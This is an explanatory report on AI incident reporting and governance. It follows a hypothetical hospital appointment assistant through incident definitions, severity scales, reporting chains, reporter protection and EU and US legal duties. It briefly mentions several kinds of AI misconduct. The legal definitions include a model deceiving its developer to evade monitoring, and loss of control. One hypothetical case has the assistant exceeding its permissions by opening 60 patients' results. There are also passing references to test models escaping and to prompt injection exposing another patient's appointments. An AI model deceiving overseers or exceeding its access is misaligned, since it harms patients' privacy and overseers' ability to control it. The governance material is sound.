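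1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
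3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if they aren't certain.

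### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these definitions with several others. The most important difference it found is whether harm must have occurred. The OECD and the EU require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused it. California requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of incident, all except deception. Legislators chose this deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill notes that amendments narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm".

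It can be hard to tell whether harm occurred. In an early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The entries rely on public sources such as news articles, which often don't cover what later happened to the people involved. A hospital can usually phone the patient, so it should have fewer unclear cases.

The definitions also differ in how closely the AI system must be connected to the harm. The AI Incident Database requires only that the system be implicated. The European Commission asks whether the harm would, or probably would, have happened without the system's failure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a direct link to the system's behaviour, and the AI Incident Database acknowledges that not all of its incidents meet that standard. If the man with the tight chest would also have ignored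 a nurse's advice, the assistant was implicated in his heart attack but may not have caused it.

### Malfunctions, breaches and complaints

Under the Commission's draft, a system malfunctions if any of its functions doesn't perform as intended, or if it falls short of the performance stated in its documentation. An hour of downtime is therefore a malfunction even if no patient notices. But a system can also harm people while working perfectly, for example if a fraudster uses it to write convincing letters. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AI Incident Database's presentation to a US government workshop, says the database doesn't call its entries failures or malfunctions because neither word covers intended harm.

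A security breach compromises data or services, for instance by exposing them to the wrong people or making them unavailable. It may have nothing to do with AI, as when someone steals a laptop. If a patient uses prompt injection to make the assistant list another patient's appointments, the event is both a breach and an AI incident. The group should give it both labels, because the security team will want to know how the attack worked and the committee whether the assistant should have had access to those appointments.

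A user complaint is a report about an event, and it may be mistaken. Three patients can complain about the same wrong booking, and a patient who doesn't know that software read his message is unlikely to complain about the software. The AI Incident Database records reports and incidents separately for this reason. In 2024 it had more than 3,000 reports about some 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Complaints are still worth recording, because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

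### Five hard cases

The table applies three of the definitions to the hospital group's assistant. The last column assumes that the assistant is a high-risk system and not a medical device.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse stops a wrong reply before it goes out | Hazard | Incident | Not a serious incident |
| One fault affects 400 patients slightly | Incident | Incident | Probably not serious |
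| The same fault returns after a repair | Incident | Incident | Probably not serious |
| The assistant works as designed, but a nurse relies on it too much | Incident | Incident | Probably a serious incident |
| The assistant exceeds its permission without visible harm | Hazard, or incident if it broke the law | Incident or issue | Probably not serious |

In the first case, the assistant drafts a reply offering the man with the tight chest an appointment next week. A nurse reads the draft, deletes it and phones him. Nobody is harmed, so this would count as an incident only under the AI Incident Database's definition, and the database's editors would hear of it only if someone published or submitted the story.

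In the second case, an update makes the assistant misread dates, and 400 patients lose a morning and perhaps some pay. This counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes financial loss. Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Under the Commission's draft, seriousness depends partly on the scale and monetary value of the harm, but 400 wasted mornings would probably not be serious enough. That could change if one of the patients received a cancer diagnosis too late. It could also change if the fault affected only patients who write in Turkish, because the Commission's examples of reportable infringements include systems that exclude people by ethnicity.

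The vendor repairs the fault on a Tuesday, but the fault returns the following Monday and misplaces another 30 appointments. Under all three definitions, the second episode counts if its harm is of the kind and size the definition requires, and a failed repair doesn't by itself make the episode serious.

Overreliance is the most contestable case. The assistant misses a few urgent messages, within the 1% that the committee accepted. The nurse is supposed to read everything, but after months of correct labels she skims the messages marked "routine", overlooks the man's mention of a tight chest, and he has a heart attack. The OECD's definition covers the use of a system as well as its malfunction, and its reporting framework lists overreliance as a possible cause. The Commission gives a very similar example of indirect causation, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and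 a doctor then fails to detect an illness.

The vendor could object that the assistant performed as promised and the nurse made the error, but this objection seems weak. The Commission's draft gives the objection some support, because it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and excludes harm from unexpected user errors. But the draft also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents, and anyone who has worked with reliable software could have expected the nurse to start skimming.

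In the last case, the assistant opens 60 patients' test results without permission, to work out which scan each patient needs. It shows the results to nobody. The OECD's definition counts a breach of a law protecting fundamental rights as harm in itself, so if the access broke data protection law, it was an incident even though no patient noticed. Otherwise it looks like a hazard. The EU's definition has a similar clause, but the Commission reads it as covering only significant interference with rights on a large scale. For the AI Incident Database, the answer depends on whether the results came close to reaching someone who shouldn't see them.

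None of the five cases would be a critical safety incident in California or New York. The heart attack was a bodily injury, but it resulted from a badly sorted message, not from loss of control of a model. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during its misconfigured tests would probably not count either, although they exposed real data. Nobody was injured, and the models got out because of a misunderstanding between two companies, not by deceiving Anthropic.

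### How many incidents is that?

Sidhu and colleagues regard it as unsettled when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure counts once or many times, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or many organisations that use it. The answers can decide whether a law applies. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries refers to a single incident, so two episodes with 30 victims each exceed it only if they count as one incident.

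The AI Incident Database gives one number to each specific event or "traceable episode" and attaches all the reports about it. It also introduced the "variant" because some systems produce many incidents.

The hospital group could count one incident for each unbroken period in which a fault causes harm, and record the number of patients separately. The 400 wrong bookings would then be one incident affecting 400 patients, and the 30 bookings after the failed repair would be a second incident, linked to the same fault. Counting patients instead would let one night dominate the annual total, and merging the two episodes would hide the failed repair from the board.

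Missed emergencies need a different rule, because an assistant that misses 1% of urgent messages has a permanent weakness rather than a fault that starts and stops. The group should count each miss that harms a patient as a separate incident.

The end date on the Commission's draft reporting form is ambiguous too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define it. It could be the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped, and their own template uses the day the system returned to normal. For the group, these dates can be weeks apart, because the vendor may correct the assistant on Tuesday while a patient waits until next month for a new scan. The group should record both dates, along with when the fault began and when someone noticed it.

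If the vendor's update makes the assistant misread dates at 20 hospital groups, each group has an incident, but all 20 incidents come from one fault. Anyone who adds up the groups' figures will count 20 and may conclude that the assistant fails in many different ways. The vendor can prevent this by giving the fault a reference number that every customer uses.

### A severity scale

The number of incidents shows little about how bad they were. Perset and Aranda list dimensions of harm that a scale might use, including reversibility and recurrence, but leave open how to judge seriousness. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording how widely harm extends, how often it occurs, how long it lasts and how great it is. One possible scale for the hospital group adds up points for four questions:

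| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst harm to any one person? | None | Slight: lost time or a small cost | Moderate: extra care, a delayed test, or private information in the wrong hands | Serious: death, a hospital stay, or a lasting or life-threatening injury |
| How many people were harmed? | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 99 | 100 or more | – |
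| Can the group put it right? | Yes | No | – | – |
| Does the fault continue? | No | Yes, or it has returned, or nobody knows | – | – |

If nobody came to harm, the group scores the harm that would probably have followed if the check that worked had failed, and marks the score with a P for "potential". The word "probably" matters, because with enough imagination any mistake can end in a death. The five cases then come out as follows:

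| Case | Harm | People | Put right? | Continues? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse stops a wrong reply | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | P6 |
| 400 wrong bookings, fault repaired | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 more after the repair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The nurse relies on the label | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The assistant opens 60 patients' results | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | P5 |

The deleted reply and the heart attack get the same score because the assistant made the same mistake both times, and the outcomes differed only because of the nurse's attention. The second round of wrong bookings scores as high as the first, though it affected less than a tenth as many patients, because the repair had failed. The organisation could require that the committee's chair be told the same day about any incident scoring 4 or more.

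The points are a matter of judgement, so the group should test them on past events before relying on them. A single death scores at least 5, but a leak of hundreds of patients' records can reach 6 while it continues. Many people would object to this ranking, which makes more sense as a measure of urgency because someone can still stop the leak. Once the leak has stopped, its score falls to 5, so the record should show the highest score as well as the current one.

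Early scores will often be wrong. Reporters using Sidhu and colleagues' template mark facts such as the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and the group could do the same for each answer. The harm score for the 400 bookings, for example, is an estimate until someone checks whether any of those patients was waiting for an urgent diagnosis.

### Why the group's definition should be broader than the law's

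The group should record near misses and hazards as well as incidents, because harm is too rare to learn from quickly. At the committee's 1% limit, the assistant would miss about ten urgent messages a year, and perhaps one of those misses would harm someone. A group that records only harm would then have one event to study instead of ten, even though the other nine would have revealed the same weakness. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

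A legal definition has a different purpose, because it creates duties and liability. Companies have to know when they must report, and officials have to read the reports. The Commission defends its focus on serious incidents by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. But a fault that slightly harms three patients at each of 200 hospitals, 600 people in all, may never be reported to an authority. Some researchers therefore want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Authorities could then detect such faults, but only if they had the staff or software to find the patterns in the reports.

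The same objection applies inside the hospital. Suppose the assistant replies to 1,000 messages a week, nurses correct 3% of the replies, and each correction counts as a near miss that takes 20 minutes to review. The reviews would take ten hours a week, most of it spent on minor errors such as naming the wrong parking entrance. Reviewers who read 27 trivial reports may well skim the three that matter, much as the nurse skimmed the messages marked "routine".

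But under a broad definition, the group has to record every incident without having to investigate each one. A nurse could mark a correction as trivial with one click and write a report only if the reply might have caused more than slight harm. If three of the 30 qualify, the reviews take one hour. The number of trivial corrections is still useful, because a jump from 27 to 60 in a week suggests that something has changed. Nurses will sometimes misjudge what is trivial, so the system owner should reread a few of the corrections marked trivial each week.

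Whoever scores an event should separately check whether it meets a legal definition, because the score doesn't determine that. Opening the 60 test results caused no visible harm, but the privacy officer may still have to treat it as a data breach.

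## How failures are reported inside an organisation and to its partners

At 9:10 on a Tuesday, a nurse in the hospital group opens a message from a patient asking which painkiller he can take for his chest. She sees that he had mentioned chest tightness the evening before, when the AI assistant moved his appointment to the following week. She phones him, and he sets off for the emergency department. Nobody knows yet whether the delay has harmed him.

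Five other parties need part of what the nurse knows. The table shows the path of her report to each of them and back to her, with suggested deadlines for a case in which someone may be in danger.

| From and to | What the sender passes on | Deadline | Who acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse to system owner | A first report with a link to the conversation | As soon as she has phoned the patient | The system owner, within 30 minutes |
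| System owner to committee chair | The report, a provisional severity score, and whether the assistant is still running | Same day | The chair |
| System owner to vendor | Time, versions, the message without names, and whether the fault continues | 4 hours if it may continue, otherwise 24 | A named engineer, with a reference number |
| Vendor to model developer | An invented message that produces the same error, with the model version and settings | 24 hours | The developer's support or safety team |
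| Committee chair to foundation | A summary without patient data | Same day if the assistant stops, otherwise five working days | The grant manager |
| System owner to nurse | What she decided and why | Two working days, and again when the case closes | The nurse, who can object |

Each sender removes details about the patient as the report moves further from the hospital. The system owner has to be able to find the patient, but the model developer only needs a message that makes its model fail in the same way.

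The person who takes on the next step should acknowledge the report, because an automatic reply shows only that the message arrived. If the system owner hasn't answered within 30 minutes, the nurse phones the manager on call, who can suspend the assistant under the group's charter. The system owner contacts the vendor without waiting for the committee to meet.

The last outside step, reporting to the developer, is the least certain because the hospital group has no contract with it. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. The others may have one they don't describe, so the group should ask the vendor for the developer's contact point before it signs.

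The group's deadlines should also run from the nurse's report. In the template from Watts and colleagues, the 48 hours for notifying the board start only when management confirms a material incident, so a manager who takes a week to confirm it can notify the board nine days after the nurse's report and still be on time.

### Notice from the vendor

The vendor will sometimes know about a fault first. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that give vendors at most 72 hours to report a breach of customer data. If the group receives 1,000 messages a week, the assistant handles about 430 in 72 hours, including eight or nine urgent ones. The group wants a 24-hour limit in its contract, which would reduce the number of urgent messages handled within the reporting period to about three.

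The Council also allows 30 days for reporting a change of model provider, although it wants advance notice of any material model update. A vendor could read this as permission to switch to another company's model and report it a month later. The group's contract should therefore treat such a switch as a material update.

A notice can go unread even if it arrives on time, for instance if the vendor sends it to a project manager who has left. The contract should name an address that someone checks at weekends. Twice a year, the vendor could send a test notice on a Saturday, and the group could measure how long a person takes to answer.

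### What the first report contains

The nurse should be able to finish the first report in two or three minutes. Hers might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Happened Monday 19:42, noticed Tuesday 9:10 | Known |
| System version | Model and vendor's instructions, copied from the log | Known |
| Input and output | Link to the conversation | Known |
| Action taken by the assistant | Moved Tuesday's appointment by a week and alerted no nurse | Known |
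| Action taken by staff | Phoned the patient and sent him to the emergency department | Known |
| Harm | Care delayed by about 13 hours, effect on his health unclear | Unknown |
| Does the fault continue? | The assistant is still answering messages | Unknown |
| Other doubts | Did it miss other messages last night? Did the version change? | Unknown |

A button beside the conversation can fill in the first three fields. If the nurse has to look up which model version wrote a reply, she may put off sending the form.

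In Sidhu and colleagues' template, reporters describe only what the system did and put suspected causes in a separate field. This is good practice for nurses too. If the nurse writes that last night's update broke the assistant, people may spend the morning examining an update that had nothing to do with the failure. The template also marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and reports on the same incident share a number. When the emergency department calls at noon, the system owner can add the result to the nurse's report without overwriting what the nurse knew at 9:25.

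The full template has about 30 fields because it is meant to inform an outside body. Watts and colleagues' board notice is shorter, and its instructions put speed before completeness, but it still includes estimated financial exposure and likely media attention. A nurse's form should include neither, since managers can work them out later.

### Who notices failures

People notice many AI failures that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's own incident records. It compares hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, which engineers had resolved or brought under control, with an equal number from other cloud services. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and monitors detected the rest. In the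 other services, people reported only 13.7%.

The gap is probably partly because the services were new, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of software, which can detect a crash or a slow reply but record a fluent wrong answer as a success. Of the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 14.5% were mainly bad output from a service that appeared to be working, and users often had to report these themselves. The moved appointment is the same kind of failure.

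The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so the study can't measure how many failures went unnoticed. It covers one company, where many staff are paid to look for faults, and its data end in early 2024. A hospital's percentage could be quite different.

Engineers dismissed 6.6% of people's reports on generative AI as false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But 14.3% of people's reports had to be passed to another team, compared with about 9% of the alerts, partly because an alert usually identifies the service that failed. The hospital group should therefore take a nurse's report at least as seriously as a monitor's alert. It shouldn't expect her to know who ought to receive the report, and can solve that problem by using one inbox for everything.

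The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants clinicians to have an easy way to report bad AI output, separate from ordinary IT tickets. Otherwise a report of a missed emergency can wait behind routine IT requests. The channel should also accept reports about administrative tools, because one limited to clinical tools might have had no place for the nurse's report on the appointment assistant. IHI's *AI Governance*, advice from leaders at ten American healthcare organisations, recommends internal reporting of harm and treats non-clinical software as part of governance.

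Patients can report a problem with the assistant only if they know the assistant exists. The Council requires software that talks to patients to identify itself as AI, and the group could add a telephone number to every reply. If patients can complain only by message, the assistant will sort the complaints about itself. Clerks who take complaints by phone should ask whether the patient had already received an automatic reply.

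Monitoring software and vendors should send their reports to the same inbox as staff. If the nightly test on stored urgent messages produces more than three misses, the software should open a report automatically and fill in the version. Someone who sees a vendor's notice about date errors at another hospital alongside a clerk's report of an oddly empty clinic might then connect the two.

### Sorting the reports

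Reporting a problem and declaring an incident should be separate steps. In the sample responsibility table in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an engineer declares the incident and an incident commander is accountable for that decision. This suits a technology company, but a nurse who notices a problem has no engineer working beside her. She should be able to report it without deciding whether it is an incident, and a trained person on duty should classify the report.

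The Coalition sorts incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on patients or customers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council adds when the system was failing and whether it still is. At the hospital group, the person sorting reports can start by asking whether anyone could be in danger now. If so, or if nobody knows, that person telephones the system owner. Reports that score 4 or more on the group's severity scale, and any possible leak of private information, need a decision the same day. The rest can wait for a weekly review.

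The nurse's report takes priority because the assistant is still running and nobody knows what else it missed. The system owner must then find any other patients affected. She can have two nurses read every message the assistant has handled since it last passed the nightly test. If that was Sunday night, they have perhaps 200 messages to read, which takes less than two hours between them.

When several reports concern one fault, the sorter should link them without deleting any, so that each reporter still gets an answer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that automatic rules for suppressing alerts never hide severe alerts or new types of alert. The same should apply to reports from people, since the first sign of a new fault may be a single strange complaint.

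Engineers tend to leave minor reports until later, which is a sensible use of their time. In the Microsoft data, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve. But ten complaints about slightly wrong appointment times may be early signs of the date fault that later misplaces 400 bookings, so someone should read each week's minor reports together.

### Why people stay silent

Hospitals have had incident reporting systems for decades, but the systems miss a great deal. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's watchdog (HHS OIG), examines whether hospitals had recorded cases of harm that inspectors had already identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 events among Medicare patients who had left hospital in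 October 2018. Of these events, 49% appeared in none of the hospitals' reporting or surveillance systems, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether another 16% did.

TechTarget describes this as an improvement on the 2012 figure of 86%. Some of the change may come from what the inspectors counted. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the earlier study looked for incident reports, while the later one also accepted other surveillance systems.

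Staff hadn't recognised 46% of the missed events as harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital didn't normally record. Fear doesn't explain either group. However, the hospitals supplied these reasons themselves, and few managers would report that their nurses were afraid of them.

People can also notice a harm without realising that the AI assistant caused it. A clerk who finds a scan booked at the wrong hospital will probably assume that a colleague typed it in. The simplest remedy is to label every booking that the assistant makes or moves, so that the clerk can see where the mistake came from. Short training with real examples would also help, particularly examples of polite, fluent replies from the assistant that were wrong.

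Long forms and silence from management discourage staff from reporting failures. A nurse with 40 unread messages will skip a long form, however much she cares. If she does fill it in and hears nothing, she may not bother again. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* notes that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and that even fewer investigations led to improvements. Staff in such a hospital could reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

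People who do recognise a failure may still fear blame. The nurse who reports the missed message may be admitting that she or a colleague was supposed to read it. Commercial confidentiality can also stop whole organisations from reporting failures. A hospital may believe that its contract forbids it to warn another hospital about the vendor's product, and a vendor may keep quiet about a fault because describing it would reveal something about another customer. The contract should state that confidentiality never covers facts people need to prevent harm, and that either side may share a description of a fault once it has removed the names of patients and customers.

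Failures can go unreported even when reporting is mandatory. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, in a small sample, hospitals had passed on only five of the 15 recorded events that outside rules required them to report.

### Protecting people who report

The best-known system for reporting failures without fear of punishment is in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the person who sent a report to ask questions, and they remove the person's name before anyone else sees it. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally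 does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

NASA has received more than two million reports this way, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when the recipient can't punish them and silence carries a risk. The evidence that the reports prevent accidents is weaker, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people did not report.

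A hospital group can't copy all of aviation's reporting system. Pilots usually find out when they have flown at the wrong altitude, but a nurse may never learn that the AI assistant moved an appointment. A regulator can also protect pilots who report, but no outside body has comparable power over the managers and colleagues whom nurses mostly worry about. Reports are also harder to keep anonymous on a ward than among hundreds of thousands of pilots. If only two nurses handle messages on Tuesday mornings, everyone on the ward can guess who reported an error that happened at 9:10.

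The group should offer confidential reporting, in which one person knows the reporter's name and doesn't pass it on. Anonymous reporting, in which nobody knows the name, is useful as a last resort, but no one can ask the reporter what she saw, and she may never hear what came of her report.

In a small organisation, protection from retaliation matters more than secrecy, because colleagues may guess who made the report. The group's rule should forbid retaliation through dismissal, worse shifts, a poor reference or refusal to renew a contract. Someone outside the reporter's line of management should check after three months whether any of these has happened. The protection should cover honest mistakes, including the reporter's own, but not deliberate harm or falsified records.

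Watts and colleagues show how difficult it is to write such a promise. Their policy gives staff who use unapproved AI tools a non-punitive way to admit it. For a first use that involved no patient data, the employee gets a reminder and no disciplinary record, although the manager is told. If patient data was involved, the outcome depends on the hospital's privacy policy, so an employee can't be sure of leniency in the case the hospital most needs to know about. The law may require the hospital to assess the breach, but the hospital could still promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports a first, unintentional breach.

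Staff also need a route that bypasses the system owner. She is the head of patient services, so she may be the nurse's boss, and she is responsible for the assistant's results. Even if she is scrupulous, the nurse can't be certain of that. Every report should therefore also go automatically to the patient safety office, and the system owner shouldn't be able to close a serious report alone. A nurse who doesn't want to use the inbox could go to the chief nurse or to a committee member from another hospital.

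The vendor's employees may know about faults that their managers would rather not mention. Only four of the 11 developers that Sidhu and colleagues surveyed clearly describe a way for employees to escalate concerns, and small vendors may well have no such process. The group could let the vendor's engineers contact its patient safety office directly, and the contract could forbid the vendor from punishing anyone who does.

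The easiest remedy is to answer the people who report failures. On Tuesday afternoon, the system owner could write to the nurse that the patient is under observation, that two colleagues have found one other missed message, and that a nurse is again reading every message. Even "we looked into it and changed nothing, because..." is better than silence, provided the nurse can disagree. The committee can count how many reporters received a real answer within two working days.

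### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

To find out why the assistant moved the appointment, someone needs the exact message, the exact reply and the versions behind them, but the message is also a patient's private account of his health. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data protects privacy but makes an incident harder to reconstruct. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. They cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and in a small town, "the ferry captain with the tight chest" identifies the patient even without his name.

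The group can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text in one place. The nurse's report links to the conversation instead of copying it, so the patient's words don't spread through many mailboxes. Only people working on the case can open the link, and the software records who did. The logs should make any later alteration visible, which also protects the nurse if someone disputes her account.

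The system owner first writes an invented message for the vendor, modelled on the real one, and sends it to a test copy of the assistant 20 times. If the error appears, the vendor can work from the invented message. If it doesn't, the fault may depend on something in the original, such as a spelling mistake or the order of two sentences. In that case, the privacy officer decides whether the vendor may see the real text, under an agreement that limits its use and sets a date for deletion.

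Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. If the group deletes everything after six months, it will have no record left when a patient learns in the eighth month that a cancelled scan delayed his cancer diagnosis. Keeping every message for ten years would create a large store of private information that someone could steal. A compromise is to delete the text of ordinary conversations after six months but keep a short record for several years, with the time, the versions, the action taken and a code that links it to the patient. The group should keep the full text of any conversation under investigation until the case closes. The short record won't show what the patient wrote, but it will show that the assistant, not a clerk, cancelled the scan.

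### What the foundation should hear

The foundation needs to know about serious incidents, suspensions and anything that changes the schedule or the cost. It should also be told when its own grant conditions may have contributed to a failure, for example if they led the group to open the third hospital before enough nurses had learned to use the system. It doesn't need patients' messages or the names of people who report incidents, and the grant agreement should give it no right to either.

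The group may report less because the foundation funds it, even if nobody orders a cover-up. For example, a system owner who knows the grant is up for renewal in March might give a borderline case in February a 3 instead of a 4. The foundation's written promise not to withdraw money over a reported fault helps, but it can't easily cover the next grant, which is the one people worry about. So the committee chair should write to the foundation, and someone whose budget doesn't depend on the grant should check the scores.

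The foundation can also make the problem worse by treating a low number of incidents as success. At the committee's 1% limit, the assistant would miss two or three urgent messages in an average quarter and none in only about 7% of quarters. A whole year without a miss would be almost impossible. If the group reports none for a year, either the assistant is much better than the committee required or people aren't finding or reporting the misses.

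A grant manager can't tell from a low number of reported failures whether the AI system made few errors or staff missed or didn't report them. She can ask how many near misses staff reported, how quickly someone responded, and what the organisation changed as a result. She can also ask how many of the harmless errors planted in test bookings staff noticed. If they noticed only two out of ten, a record with no reported failures is weak evidence that the system is working well.

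## Reporting to authorities and shared databases

The hospital group can change the deadlines in its reporting chain because they come from its contracts and its own rules. Laws set other deadlines for reports to public authorities, which can respond by warning other hospitals or stopping a vendor from selling a product. Reporting also exposes the sender to questions and perhaps penalties, which is a good reason not to let the sender decide when to report.

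These are the main duties as they stand in December 2026:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice not before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a very large general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
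| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | An office in the state's financial services department | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | National device authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes |

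Of these six duties, only the GDPR's applies directly to the hospital group. The others apply to producers, who often depend on a hospital to tell them what happened.

### Article 73 and the operator's part in it

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks EU law in a way that harms people across several countries, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link to the system.

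The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

If the hospital group identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it, too, to report. It must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties under Article 73. The group must inform the authority even if the provider responds promptly, so AI CERTs, a certification company, understates the duty when it writes that deployers act if providers stay silent.

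Article 73 is less clear about when the vendor's 15 days begin. They run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The phrase about the deployer probably refers to cases in which the deployer has to report by itself. But a vendor that hears about a heart attack a week late can't be certain that the authority will count from the later date, so it has a reason to want the contract to require prompt notice.

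The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised the vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one, so the draft's fairly broad reading of serious harm to health remains provisional.

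### What applies in December 2026

Many pages about the AI Act, including the copy of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still give August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending law of July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections set out which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do, including under Article 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the August 2026 date may still be right.

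Even so, a duty to report on high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. The more sensible reading is that Article 73 has practical effect from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also links serious-incident reporting to a grace period. A vendor with a serious case before these dates should still ask a lawyer, because this reading depends on how two chapters fit together.

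Some systems may be exempt from the duty for longer. According to The Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities are treated separately. A vendor that replaces its underlying model every few months will find it hard to argue that the system's design has not changed significantly.

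There may also be nobody to receive an early report. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up their market surveillance authorities. Delays in doing so were among the reasons for the postponement. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system did start on that date, which should at least lead to more complaints from patients.

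### Reports about the underlying model

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendments did not change these duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

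The Act doesn't specify how many days "undue delay" allows. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

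California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must also let members of the public report incidents, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that give them reason to believe one has occurred. Neither law would require an organisation to report a badly sorted patient message.

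These laws affect the hospital group only indirectly. If the assistant's failure contributes to a death, the model developer might owe the AI Office a report, but it will learn of the death only if the vendor tells it. If one company develops both the model and the product, the AI Office may supervise the product instead of the national authority. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers of high-risk systems under the Office's exclusive supervision must now report directly to it. Before signing, the group should ask the vendor which authority supervises the product.

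### One failure, several reports

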